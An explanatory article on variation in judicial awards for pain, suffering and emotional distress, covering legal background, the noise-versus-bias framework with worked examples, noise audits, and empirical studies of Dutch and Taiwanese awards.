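# Judicial noise in damages for pain, suffering and emotional distress, and whether structured procedures reduce it

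## What are non-pecuniary damages, and why is there no correct amount?

Non-pecuniary damages are money that a court awards for losses without a market price, such as pain, distress and lost enjoyment of life. English lawyers also call them general damages, and American lawyers call them noneconomic damages. *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages* (Avraham, 2006) puts them at roughly half of all the money awarded in some areas of American personal injury law. Because no market sets the figure, two judges who agree about every fact of an injury can still award different sums for it.

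### Losses with a price and losses without one

Around 1980, Lillian Walters, a thirty-two-year-old mother of four, had a low-risk thyroid operation that left a large hole in her oesophagus. After many more operations, she had a substitute made from a piece of her colon. Eating hurt, food came back up if she lay flat, and she could expect to live like that for more than forty years. Kritzer, Liu and Vidmar (2014), in *An Exploration of “Noneconomic” Damages in Civil Jury Awards*, use her case to show what a court has to do when it sets damages. Her medical bills came to about $59,000. She had no job outside the home, but if she had, the court would have added her lost wages. Medical bills and lost wages are pecuniary losses. Future earnings have to be forecast, and experts disagree about the forecasts, but the loss is already measured in dollars.

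Her lawyer asked for $4 million in total and the jury awarded $2 million, which works out at about $33 of non-pecuniary damages for each dollar of medical bills. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the verdict, with a dissent. Medical bills are a poor guide to the injury, so the ratio is not necessarily extravagant. As Kritzer and colleagues point out, a person can suffer grievously and have almost no economic loss.

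Lawyers divide non-pecuniary losses into several kinds. Pain and suffering covers what the claimant feels, in body and mind, because of the injury and its treatment. Loss of amenity, which Americans usually call loss of enjoyment of life, covers what the claimant can no longer do. According to the article *Pain and suffering awards*, people adapt even to paraplegia and blindness and return quickly to near-normal happiness. An award for suffering alone would then be small, even though the person has lost abilities anyone would want to keep.

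The third main kind is emotional distress, which includes grief, anxiety, fear and humiliation. It often accompanies a bodily injury but can also occur alone, as when an employer discriminates against a worker, a newspaper defames someone, or a company exposes a customer's private records. In *Why ten per cent?*, Jackson (2012) recommended the same 10% rise in English damages for physical injury, nuisance, defamation and any other tort (a civil wrong) that causes suffering to individuals. Occasionally a legislature sets an amount so that the court doesn't have to value the harm. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) cites an American privacy statute that sets a minimum of $100 for each day of violation or $1,000, whichever is higher.

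Courts differ over whether to set a separate amount for each kind of non-pecuniary loss. Illinois juries do. In one case that Kritzer and colleagues describe, about a patient with a serious staph infection, the jury awarded $350,000 for loss of a normal life, $200,000 for pain and suffering, $175,000 for emotional distress and $50,000 for disfigurement, compared with medical expenses of $39,444. In another, over the death of a two-year-old, the jury awarded $1.5 million to each parent, $250,000 to one sibling and $100,000 to each of the other four for the loss of the child's society. Canadian courts customarily set a single figure. In a passage of *Andrews v Grand & Toy* (1978) reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, the Supreme Court of Canada explained that the elements can be distinguished analytically but overlap in practice, since being in pain already means losing some enjoyment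 of life. English judges also aim for a single total, and sometimes check it by considering the elements separately.

### What the law asks for

The general rule for damages is full compensation. In 1880 Lord Blackburn said that the court should find the sum that puts the injured person, as nearly as possible, in the position they would have been in without the wrong. For lost wages, a court can follow this rule by awarding the amount lost.

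Pain has no correct amount in money. In *Heil v Rankin & Anor* (2000), the Court of Appeal in London held that full compensation applies to both pecuniary and non-pecuniary loss, but conceded that any conversion of pain into money "must be essentially artificial". The judge must find a fair, reasonable and just sum, taking into account the interests of claimants, defendants and society as a whole. American jury instructions are no more definite. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal juries, *5.2 Measures of Types of Damages*, asks jurors to consider the "reasonable value" of medical care, but for pain and suffering it lists only the pain and suffering experienced. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025) tells jurors that "No fixed standard exists" and that they must use their judgment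 and common sense. A companion instruction, *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025), tells them that the verdict form will ask for the two categories separately.

Parziale (2026), in *Why the Damages Lottery Persists*, argues that courts lack both a metric and a method for setting non-pecuniary damages. The lack of a metric is better known. As Dickson J wrote in *Andrews*, "There is no medium of exchange for happiness." A judge can say with some confidence that a crushed hand is worse than a broken finger, but that ranking does not determine how much money to award for either.

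The lack of a method is clear when a claimant has two injuries. *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), a decision of the UK Supreme Court, concerned a car passenger with whiplash and two hurt knees. The trial judge started with £1,390 for the whiplash, an amount fixed by statute, and added £2,500 for the knees, for a total of £3,890. Because the two injuries caused much of the same pain, she then considered the total as a whole and deducted £790 for the overlap. English law requires this review of the total but gives no formula for the deduction, and another careful judge might have deducted £400 or £1,200.

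English courts set the amount by convention. As the UK Supreme Court explained, the sum cannot be precisely equivalent to the loss, so consistency comes from a scale of values built up by past decisions. Since 1992 an official publication has summarised that scale in ranges. Judges can use the scale to compare one injury with others, but not to establish whether awards as a whole are too high or too low. The 2021 edition went up to £403,990 for the most serious injuries, and doubling every figure in it would leave awards exactly as consistent as before. In 1999 the Law Commission, the official law reform body, recommended multiplying awards for serious injuries by between 1.5 and 2. Hong Kong's courts raised their scale in stages towards the English level as the territory grew richer, although the pain caused by a given injury had presumably not changed.

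Some conclude that non-pecuniary damages are not really compensation. Campbell's *Who Needs a Legislature?*, which criticizes how the judges raised awards in *Heil*, argues that such damages have no basis in the way courts ordinarily decide compensation. New York's highest court took a milder view in *McDougald v Garber* (1989), which Rachlinski and colleagues quote. It accepted that the idea that money can compensate for such an injury is a "legal fiction", but kept the fiction because money may give some solace and is the closest the law can come to compensating the injured person.

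The lack of a correct amount limits what research can establish, because studies of expert judgment usually compare the expert's judgment with the truth. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, gives the examples of a radiologist, whose patient either had a tumour or did not, and a weather forecaster; legal research rarely has any such criterion. Rachlinski and colleagues go further and doubt the usual view that an award measures a true value with some error, as an intelligence test measures a person's true score. On their account, a judge constructs the award on the spot from whatever the context offers. But disagreement can be measured without knowing the truth. If two judges would award the same claimant £20,000 and £60,000, nobody can prove which is wrong, but the claimant's money still depends on who hears the case. Researchers call this unwanted variability noise.

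### Who decides

In the United States, a jury often sets the amount. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial for such claims in federal courts, and most state constitutions have a similar guarantee. A judge sets the amount in a bench trial, which has no jury, and may also cut a jury's award that "shocks the conscience". Most other legal systems leave the amount to judges. England moved from juries to judges in injury cases. A 1933 statute made juries optional, and in 1966 the Court of Appeal held that judges should almost always try these cases because juries could not deliver uniform and predictable awards. When the same court decided *Heil* in 2000, juries were still normal in claims for defamation, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution.

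Much of the experimental work on damages uses jurors, or volunteers playing jurors, and the results may not apply to judges. Avraham reports that American courts do not let juries hear about awards in comparable cases. English judges work with published collections of such awards. Judges also assess damages repeatedly, usually alone, and commonly have to give reasons that a higher court can review. Jurors may do it only once in their lives, deliberate as a group, and need not explain the figure. Any of these differences could change how much awards vary, and not necessarily in the same direction.

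Court statistics can't settle whether judges and juries would award different amounts in the same case, because the two hear different cases. In *Runaway Judges?*, Helland and Tabarrok found a large gap between the average awards of American judges and juries, and traced most of it to differences in the cases that reach each. A better comparison is to ask judges what they would have awarded in cases that juries decided. In the classic study of this type, by Kalven and Zeisel, juries that found liability awarded on average 20% more than the judges said they would have (described in Wissler, Hart and Saks, *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, 1999). This modest difference doesn't show whether judges agree with one another any more than juries do. And as MacCoun notes, a difference between the two groups doesn't show which of them judged better.

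Generalizing from mock jurors to real ones seems safer. MacCoun cites a review of twenty years of experiments in which neither the realism of the trial materials nor the use of students made much systematic difference to the conclusions. But the evidence on whether verdicts change when they have real consequences was limited and contradictory.

### Why unequal awards matter

Awards can be assessed for horizontal equity, which means equal awards for equal injuries, and vertical equity, which means larger awards for worse injuries. A court could achieve either without the other. If it gave every claimant £10,000, whether for a sprained wrist or for blindness, it would achieve horizontal equity but not vertical equity.

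The most obvious objection to inconsistent awards is that they are unfair to the people in the cases. Rachlinski and colleagues compare erratic awards to a game of chance, in which some victims get too little and others a windfall. Inconsistency also makes settlement harder. Most claims never reach a judge, and the parties settle by guessing what a judge would award. If the range of likely awards is wide, each side can hold out for a favourable figure, which leads to delay and legal costs. In the last three months of 2023, the online portal for small road-accident claims in England and Wales handled 62,557 whiplash claims. In 43,159 of them the claimant also had another injury, whose value still depended on what judges usually award.

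Economists add that damages serve as a deterrent. If awards are too low, careless people and firms do not bear the full harm they cause, and if awards are too high, they give up useful activities. Deterrence seems to depend more on the average award than on how much awards vary, because an insurer or hospital group that pays hundreds of claims will pay close to the average per claim. A claimant usually has only one case, so the variation does not average out for them.

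Consistency cannot be the only aim. Avraham observes that abolishing pain-and-suffering damages would also reduce variation, because every claimant would receive nothing. In *Heil*, the Court of Appeal warned against attaching "excessive importance" to consistency if doing so froze awards at a level that had become inadequate.

### Describing the spread of awards

Suppose seven judges read the same file and award £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000, £40,000, £45,000 and £85,000.

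The mean award, which is the total divided by seven, is £40,000. The median, which is the middle award when all seven are put in order, is £35,000. The mean is higher because the one generous judge's award raises it.

The standard deviation describes how far awards typically lie from the mean. Squaring each award's distance from the £40,000 mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives £20,000. Researchers who treat the seven judges as a sample of a larger group divide the sum of the squares by six instead of seven, and get about £21,600. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the awards. The middle of the three awards below the median is £25,000 and the middle of the three above it is £45,000, so the range is £20,000.

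Relative spread measures variation in proportion to the size of the awards. The usual measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 50% here. Two changes to the example show why more than one measure is useful.

| | Original awards | Top award rises to £155,000 | Every award halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | £40,000 | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| Median | £35,000 | £35,000 | £17,500 |
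| Standard deviation | £20,000 | about £43,600 | £10,000 |
| Interquartile range | £20,000 | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| Relative spread | 50% | about 87% | 50% |

One extreme award can more than double the standard deviation while leaving the median and interquartile range unchanged. Halving every award halves the standard deviation, but the judges still disagree in the same proportions. A reform that merely makes awards smaller can therefore appear to make them more consistent if only the spread in pounds is reported.

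Real awards are often more lopsided than these. In *Diverging Decisions?*, an experiment on verdict procedures, 119 mock jurors who either found for the plaintiff or were unsure proposed awards from $0 to $1 million. The median was $10,000 and the mean $47,628, with an interquartile range of $37,500 and a standard deviation of $131,544. The relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 276%, though that figure pools jurors from different experimental conditions, and none of them was a judge.

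## What is noise in awards, and how is it measured?

The usual framework for studying noise comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision-making specialist Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They treat a judgment as a measurement in which the human mind is the instrument. Collins illustrates the difference between bias and noise with a bathroom scale in a blog post also titled *Noise*. The scale is biased if it always reads four kilograms too heavy, and noisy if its reading changes each time the same person steps on it.

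### Noise and bias

If a case had a known correct award, bias and noise would together make up the whole error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial for cancer doctors, give the book's formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An award's error is the award minus the correct amount. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose three judges read the same file and award £20,000, £10,000 and £30,000, when the correct amount is known to be £25,000. In thousands of pounds, the errors are −5, −15 and +5, and the average of their squares is 91.7. The bias is −5, so squared bias accounts for 25 of that average, and squared noise accounts for the remaining 66.7.

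If the correct amount were instead £50,000, the errors would be −30, −40 and −20, the mean squared error would rise to 966.7 and the squared bias to 900. The squared noise would still be 66.7, because changing the correct amount shifts all three errors equally and so doesn't change the distances between them. Calculating the bias in these awards therefore requires knowing the correct amount, but calculating the noise does not. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, compares this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where the bullet holes show how scattered the shots were but not how close they came to the bullseye.

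Researchers can still detect some biases between groups, for example by giving judges two versions of a file that differ only in the claimant's sex. If the average awards differ, the judges are treating somebody wrongly, although the awards don't show whether one sex gets too little or the other too much.

Bias here means a statistical error in one direction, a narrower meaning than the everyday one. Wahid and colleagues explain that a psychological bias can cause either statistical bias or noise, depending on whether people share it. For example, a lawyer's inflated demand would add only bias if it raised every judge's award by £10,000, but would also add noise if it swayed some judges and not others.

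### Dividing up the disagreement

System noise is the whole spread of awards that different judges would give in the same case. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some judges are more generous on average than others. The rest is pattern noise, which arises because judges react differently to particular cases. Statisticians call the square of a standard deviation the variance, and it is the variances that add up:

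system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose three judges each decide the same three cases, with these results in thousands of pounds.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 | 50 | 110 | 60 |
| Judge B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Judge C | 30 | 30 | 120 | 60 |
| Case mean | 20 | 40 | 90 | 50 |

The injuries get worse from left to right, so awards should differ between columns. Noise is the variation within a column. The system variance is the average squared distance between each award and the mean for its case. This average is 66.7 in Cases 1 and 2 and 1,266.7 in Case 3, so the system variance across the three cases is 466.7.

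The level variance is the average squared difference between each judge's mean and the overall mean of 50. Judges A and C each have means 10 above the overall mean, and Judge B's is 20 below, so the level variance is 200.

The pattern variance is the average squared difference between the actual awards and those the judges would make if they differed only in generosity. Judge A would then award 10 more than the case mean every time, which gives 30, 50 and 100. Judge A's actual awards differ from these by −10, 0 and +10. The differences are +10, +20 and −30 for Judge B, and 0, −20 and +20 for Judge C. The nine squares average 266.7, and 200 plus 266.7 is 466.7.

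Taking the square roots of the variances converts them back into pounds. System noise is about £21,600, which is the typical difference between a claimant's award and the average of what the three judges would give. Moving a case from one of these judges to another would change the award by about £26,700 on average. Moving the third claimant's case from Judge A to Judge B would reduce the award by £70,000.

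Level noise, which comes from the luck of drawing a strict or generous judge, is about £14,100. Claimants who draw Judge B get £30,000 less on average than those who draw either other judge, and local lawyers could learn this and advise their clients accordingly.

Pattern noise is about £16,300, and lawyers would find it harder to predict. Judges A and C award the same average amount but disagree about every case. The second claimant would get £20,000 more from Judge A, while the third would get £10,000 more from Judge C.

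Pattern noise itself has two parts:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Stable pattern noise reflects a judge's lasting views, so it isn't random. For example, Judge B may always award little for psychological harm, and the third claimant's injury may be mainly psychological. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Gilhooly and Sleeman for the point that two judges who each follow a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ. Occasion noise is variation in what one judge would award for the same case at different times, perhaps because of tiredness or hurry.

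The table can't separate these two parts, because each judge decided each case only once. Judge C's low award in Case 2 might reflect a settled opinion or a bad morning. To find out, researchers would have to show Judge C the same file again once the judge had forgotten it. Suppose the first award was £30,000 and the second is £42,000. In thousands of pounds, the difference is 12, and half its square, 72, estimates the occasion variance. (Halving is necessary because chance affected both awards.) An estimate from one pair of awards is unreliable, but the average over many pairs would be usable. With only three cases, a bad morning also lowers a judge's mean, so some of the apparent level noise may be occasion noise too.

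Experts can judge the same case quite differently the second time they see it. Collins reports that when pathologists unknowingly assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their first and second assessments was 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Differences between injuries should not count as noise. The variance of all nine awards around the overall mean of 50 is 1,333.3, but 866.7 of that comes from differences between the case means, which vertical equity requires. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, define system noise as the standard deviation of the whole table. Applied to awards, that definition would treat judges as noisier the more they distinguished between minor and serious injuries.

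The largest component of system noise varies from field to field. In a summary of their book, Sibony and Sunstein write that it is often pattern noise, though people think first of strict and lenient judges. Grant reviewing seems to fit their claim. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders and measured how far each score lay from the average for its application. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in that distance. Their measure is not quite level noise, and grant reviewers are not judges, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few unusually strict or generous people cause most disagreement.

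### Large awards and the choice of scale

Case 3 accounts for about 90% of the system variance in the example, although the judges disagree just as much in proportion about Case 1, where the highest award is also three times the lowest. Squaring exaggerates the contribution of large awards, since a gap of £80,000 counts sixteen times as much as a gap of £20,000. The problem is worse with real awards. Sunstein (2025) notes in *Noisy Law* that money is a scale with a zero but no upper limit, and that judgments on such scales typically include a few very high figures. One catastrophic injury in a sample can therefore determine the result.

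One solution is to measure proportional differences. Collins describes a method that Kahneman and three colleagues used in the *Harvard Business Review*. The noise between two judges is the difference between their awards divided by the average of the two. Awards of £200 and £400 differ by £200 and average £300, so the noise is about 67%. The noise for a case is the average over all pairs of judges. On this measure, the noise in the three example cases is about 69%, 34% and 67%.

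Taking logarithms of the awards has a similar effect and still allows the division into level and pattern noise. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so the step from £10,000 to £20,000 is the same size as the step from £100,000 to £200,000. The calculation in pounds assumed that Judge B always awards £20,000 less than the case mean, which would leave the claimant in Case 1 with nothing. A strict judge probably awards a certain percentage less instead, which is a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale.

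The choice of scale can change whether level noise or pattern noise is larger. If the nine awards are converted from pounds to logarithms, Case 3's share of the system variance falls from 90% to 50%. Level noise rises from 43% of the system variance to 55%, overtaking pattern noise. This would matter to a court deciding whether to concentrate on its strictest judges.

Neither scale is always right. An award of zero has no logarithm, so researchers must deal with zeros separately. A proportional measure also gives a disagreement between awards of £1,000 and £3,000 the same weight as one between £100,000 and £300,000, though the second matters far more to the people involved. Reporting results on both scales avoids either distortion.

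### How to run a noise audit

Court records alone can't supply a table like the one above, because normally only one judge decides each case. If a court assigns cases at random, researchers can compare the judges' averages to detect level noise. But Judges A and C have the same average, so this comparison would miss their disagreements over individual cases.

Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, shows that two judges' overall voting rates in yes-or-no decisions can leave a wide range of possible disagreement. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on those percentages alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. Because the justices vote on the same cases, Fischman could observe the actual disagreement rate, which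 was 41%.

A noise audit avoids the problem by having many judges decide the same cases independently. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* describes a procedure based on an appendix to the book. It begins with a team of people who know the work well, a project manager, and a senior sponsor responsible for the quality of the judgments. In an audit of damages awards, the sponsor might be the head of a group of courts.

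The team then writes the cases. This is the most important step, because participants will dismiss the results if the cases are not believable. A file for an injury case might contain medical reports, the claimant's statement and photographs of scars. It should state that the defendant is liable and that the parties have agreed on the lost earnings, so that judges disagree only about the non-pecuniary part. The files should range from minor to severe injuries. To measure occasion noise, the team would need to show the same judges some files again later, with names and incidental details changed.

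The team then prepares a questionnaire for the judges to complete after deciding the cases. It asks which facts mattered most to them, which may help explain their disagreements. Before the study starts, the team shows the sponsor the files and asks for objections. The sponsor also agrees to accept the results, and says how much disagreement it expects and how much would be acceptable. This commitment makes it harder to blame an embarrassing result on the files.

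The judges work at the same time but separately, and their answers stay anonymous. Independence is essential because, as Sibony explained in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, people who hear a senior colleague's estimate first tend to move towards it and hide how much they disagree. The organisers describe the exercise as a study of decision-making and don't mention noise. Finally, the team calculates the system noise, splits it into its parts, looks for causes in the questionnaires and recommends changes.

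Noise audits often surprise the organisations that commission them, although the examples here do not concern damages. An investment firm gave its analysts identical financial data on a company and found that two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average. At an insurer that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the noise in premiums was five times what executives expected. In a study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

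Fischman lists the usual criticisms of audits. Judges read a written summary, hear no argument from either side, write no reasons and affect no real person, so their awards could be either more or less variable than awards in court. Some judges may also refuse to take part if they fear the results will encourage reforms they oppose. Fischman finds sentencing councils more credible. In these councils, judges independently recommend sentences for real offenders before discussing them, and courts could do the same with damages.

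### Decision hygiene

Kahneman and his co-authors call their remedies decision hygiene. Handwashing protects people from germs they never identify, and a judge can likewise follow these procedures without knowing what would have distorted the award. The table below draws on Thunderguy's *Noise*, a short review of their book that sets out its six principles, and on Sibony's advice in McKinsey Quarterly to choose better judges. The second and third columns apply each technique to damages.

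| Technique | What it could mean for damages | Step of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Choose better judges | Send injury claims to judges with a record of consistent awards | Assigning the case |
| Delay intuition and limit irrelevant information | Make findings about the injury before thinking of a sum or seeing the lawyers' figures | Reading the evidence |
| Structure the judgment | Assess pain, duration and lost activities separately | Assessing severity |
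| Prefer relative judgments | Decide which known cases are worse and which are milder | Ranking the injury |
| Take the outside view | Look at awards in similar cases before considering what is unusual about this one | Choosing a starting figure |
| Use guidelines or algorithms | Apply an official table or a formula | Converting severity into money |
| Combine independent judgments | Ask several judges for a figure and award the average | Fixing the final sum |

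Kahneman considered structure the most important of these, according to Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022). He compared it to a structured job interview, in which the interviewer assesses each quality separately instead of relying on a general impression.

The techniques should affect different kinds of noise. A table of amounts should mainly reduce level noise, since strict and generous judges start from the same figures. Separate assessments could reduce pattern noise by making every judge consider the same things, but much of that noise will remain if one judge gives psychological harm twice the weight another does. Averaging reduces every kind of noise, but not a bias that all the judges share. An algorithm that returns the same output for the same input has no noise, but Sibony and Sunstein warn that it may add bias if its training data are biased. They also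 accept that eliminating noise completely may not be worthwhile.

### Is the variation really unwanted?

The framework counts all variation between judges in the same case as noise, but some of it may be lawful disagreement. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony stresses that "unwanted" is essential to the definition, because variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. His example of unwanted variation is two doctors giving the same patient different diagnoses, when at least one of them must be wrong. The example doesn't carry over to damages for pain, because the law requires only a reasonable sum, and £20,000 and £30,000 may both be reasonable for the same injury.

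Fischman distinguishes inconsistency from legal error and from indeterminacy, which is the share of cases where the law requires no single result. Researchers can measure inconsistency from decisions alone if they see several judges decide the same cases, but they can't measure error or indeterminacy separately. If two judges disagree, either the law allowed both answers or one judge was wrong, and the decisions don't show which.

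More consistency is also not always an improvement. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate. Something like this could happen with damages. An English judge who had started awarding more for serious injuries in 1999, when the Law Commission recommended it, would have looked noisy in an audit.

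Kahneman argues that judges should be interchangeable. Courts, like insurers, are meant to speak with "one voice" (*Daniel Kahneman on noise*, The Conversation). In the worked example, Judges A and B might both have acted lawfully in Case 3, but no rule of law explains why the claimant should receive £70,000 less because Judge B heard the case. Fischman argues that equal treatment matters more where the law doesn't determine the outcome but still calls for treating similar people alike. That describes non-pecuniary damages well. Some legal theorists reply that an unequal outcome is only a sign that one of the decisions departed from the law, not an injustice in itself.

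The size of the disagreement matters too. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that grant reviewers can have good reasons to disagree, but compare reviewing to taking a temperature twice. A thermometer is still useful if its readings differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason. The objection is therefore persuasive for small differences but weak for threefold ones. It also gives the sponsor of an audit good reason to say in advance how much disagreement is acceptable.

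### Does an award measure anything?

The framework treats an award as a measurement, whereas Rachlinski and colleagues think that judges construct it from the context. Removing prejudice and getting judges to measure harm alike could make awards reliable if they were measurements, but would not be enough if judges construct them. People don't look up a stored value when asked what they would pay for a house or an iPad. They know that the house is worth more, but the exact figure they give depends on mood, recent decisions and much else. Psychologists call this "arbitrary coherence", meaning that the order makes sense although the numbers are arbitrary.

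An experiment by Frederick and Mochon, described by Rachlinski and colleagues, shows where the arbitrariness may enter. People who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but their estimates of its height and of how many grand pianos would equal its weight did not change. Thinking about the raccoon changed only how people converted their sense of the giraffe's weight into pounds.

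If awards have no correct amount, the formula for mean squared error does not apply to them. System noise can still be divided into its components, because every number in the worked example came from comparing awards with each other. Claimants in that example face the same chance variation in their awards whether or not a true value exists.

The objection still affects how to interpret an audit. If context shapes awards, results from judges who read tidy files in a quiet room may not apply to a courtroom. Low noise could also be misleading. If every file mentioned the same irrelevant figure of £100,000 and all the judges drifted towards it, their awards would become more alike without being better justified, and averaging them would not remove the shared bias.

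Some evidence suggests that people agree on how serious a harm or wrong is even when they disagree about money. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews experiments in which members of the public judged defendants' misconduct. Their ratings on a scale of zero to six largely agreed, but their dollar amounts varied enormously. These were lay people setting punitive damages, which punish the defendant, so the result may not hold for judges compensating pain. If it does, ranking injuries is something like measuring them, but the sum awarded for each depends on a convention.

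A convention is enough to make some awards mistaken. If courts have built up a scale from past decisions, as English courts have, then awarding five times the usual amount for an ordinary broken wrist is a mistake by that scale. Researchers could also use the scale to measure bias.

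## How much do awards differ in court records?

Awards in court records, unlike those in a noise audit, come from judges who heard real people and knew that somebody would have to pay. Only one judge normally decides each claim, so researchers have to compare many similar claims. These studies find that the facts of a case predict awards fairly well, often accounting for at least half of the variation, but they reveal much less about individual judges.

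Researchers usually use regression, which estimates how much awards rise or fall with each recorded fact, such as the severity of the injury or the claimant's age. It also gives R², the share of the variation in awards that those facts account for. In the earlier example of three judges and three cases, differences between the cases made up 65% of the variance of the nine awards. A regression with perfect information about those cases would therefore have an R² of 65%, and the other 35% would be noise. Real researchers never have perfect information, so the variation their regressions leave unexplained is a mixture of noise and the effects of facts that nobody recorded.

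R² also depends on which cases are in the sample. If every claimant had a broken wrist, the facts would differ too little to explain much of the variation in awards, and R² would be close to zero even if the judges almost agreed.

### What the facts of a case can predict

In the Netherlands, crime victims can claim damages within the criminal trial, and the law requires only that the judge set a fair amount for pain and distress. Victim Support Netherlands complained that victims in similar cases might get €10,000 or €2,000, and critics spoke of Russian roulette. Augusteijn, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Smartengeld aan zeden slachtoffers voorspeld*, tested this complaint with 241 claims from Dutch sexual-crime judgments published in 2021. In many such cases the harm is mainly psychological, so the judge has no X-ray or hospital bill as a guide.

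The researchers recorded the sum claimed, the positions of the prosecution and defence, the court, the offence and its circumstances. They used a Tobit regression, which allows for awards having a lower limit of zero and, in this sample, an upper limit of the sum claimed. They then added characteristics of what the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie called the "ideal victim", the kind of victim society most readily believes.

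The sum claimed was by far the strongest predictor of the award. Judges also awarded more when the defence did not contest the claim, when the offender had used violence and when the consequences were especially harmful. The victim characteristics improved the prediction further. Victims who had resisted or frozen got more than those who had apparently gone along with the acts but whom the law considers unable to consent freely, such as minors in a relationship with an adult. Victims who had previously had a consensual sexual relationship with the offender got less. The only court that stood out was the Court of Appeal in The Hague, which awarded more than the others, possibly because it hears a different type of case.

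Augusteijn and colleagues conclude that awards are predictable and that they found no sign of arbitrariness, although they accept that comparable victims may still get different sums. The conclusion about predictability is sound, because in the tests they report, the recorded facts predict awards better than chance. But those tests don't measure how far individual awards lie from the prediction, so the conclusion about arbitrariness goes further than the evidence.

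They also argue that judges abroad can't differ significantly from one another, because studies there have found awards to be predictable. But awards can be predictable even when judges differ significantly. Suppose half of all judges always award 70% of the sum claimed and the other half always award 40%. The sum claimed would still predict awards well, because larger claims would lead to larger awards. Yet a victim assigned a strict judge would get little more than half of what a generous one would award for the same claim.

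The sum claimed is also hard to interpret. Lawyers presumably ask for more when the harm is worse, so the claim may reflect suffering that the published judgment leaves out. But lawyers may also value the same harm differently. If judges follow them, equally injured victims will get unequal awards, and the inequality will count as explained variation in the regression. The victim's earlier relationship with the offender poses the same problem. R² therefore can't guarantee horizontal equity when it is high or prove that judges are noisy when it is low.

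### How far awards lie from the prediction

Studies from Taiwan give a better idea of how much of the variation in awards is unexplained. Taiwan had no juries and no official table of amounts when researchers collected these data. A few Supreme Court decisions from the 1950s and 1960s list factors to consider, including the claimant's pain, both sides' ages, education and finances, and the defendant's remorse. Judges usually copy the list into the judgment, summarise the facts and then name a sum without explaining how they reached it.

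Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Pain and Suffering Damages in Wrongful Death Cases*, examined 183 fatal car accident cases that district courts in Taiwan decided between 2008 and 2012. The victim's spouse, parents and children can each claim for their own grief there, so the sample contained 599 awards. The awards averaged about NT$1.01 million ($34,000) and ranged from NT$200,000 to NT$5 million, with a relative spread of 65%.

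Their regression predicted the logarithm of the award for all 599 relatives, mainly from the relationship to the victim, the number of claimants, the victim's share of the blame, the other sums the defendant had to pay, whether an employer was also a defendant, and the court and year. The R² was 54%. It reached 86% among the 124 relatives for whom the judgment also gave the victim's age and both sides' incomes. But that model estimated nearly thirty effects from 124 awards, many of them to members of the same family, so some of the close fit is probably luck and 54% is a safer guide.

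Even with an R² of 54%, awards can differ greatly from the predicted amounts. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, as they roughly do, an award typically differs from its prediction by a factor of about 1.5. About one award in three would then be more than 50% above the predicted amount or more than a third below it.

Some of that gap must reflect details that judges could see but researchers couldn't, such as how close the family was. Some of it comes from rounding. Just over half of the awards were multiples of NT$500,000, so a judge who thought NT$1.2 million was about right might well have awarded NT$1 million or NT$1.5 million. The rest may come from differences between judges, but the regression can't show how much.

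Some of the explained variation in awards has nothing to do with how much anyone suffered. Relatives got about 25% more when an employer was also a defendant, and less when the defendant already had to pay a lot in other damages relative to his or her income. These differences are not necessarily mistakes, because Taiwanese law lets judges consider both sides' finances.

One comparison in the study does hold the judge constant, because relatives often sued together. In 65 cases both the spouse and an adult child of the victim claimed. The spouse got more in 44 of them, the same in 21, and never less. When parents and spouses claimed in the same case, a parent got more than the spouse in only three of 61 comparisons. Parents' overall average was higher, at about NT$1.35 million against NT$1.11 million for spouses, mainly because parents often sue alone after the death of someone around twenty.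 Taiwanese judges seem to rank the relatives' losses in roughly the same order, even when they disagree about what each loss is worth.

The same group studied 323 awards for non-fatal injuries in *Pain and Suffering Damages in Personal Injury Cases* (Chang, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2017). About 90% came from car accidents and the rest from medical malpractice. The researchers classified injuries as minor or serious and used medical expenses to capture finer differences. Awards rose with the seriousness of the injury, the medical expenses and the sum the claimant requested. They did not rise with the claimant's income, which is reassuring because there is no evidence that the same injury causes higher earners more pain.

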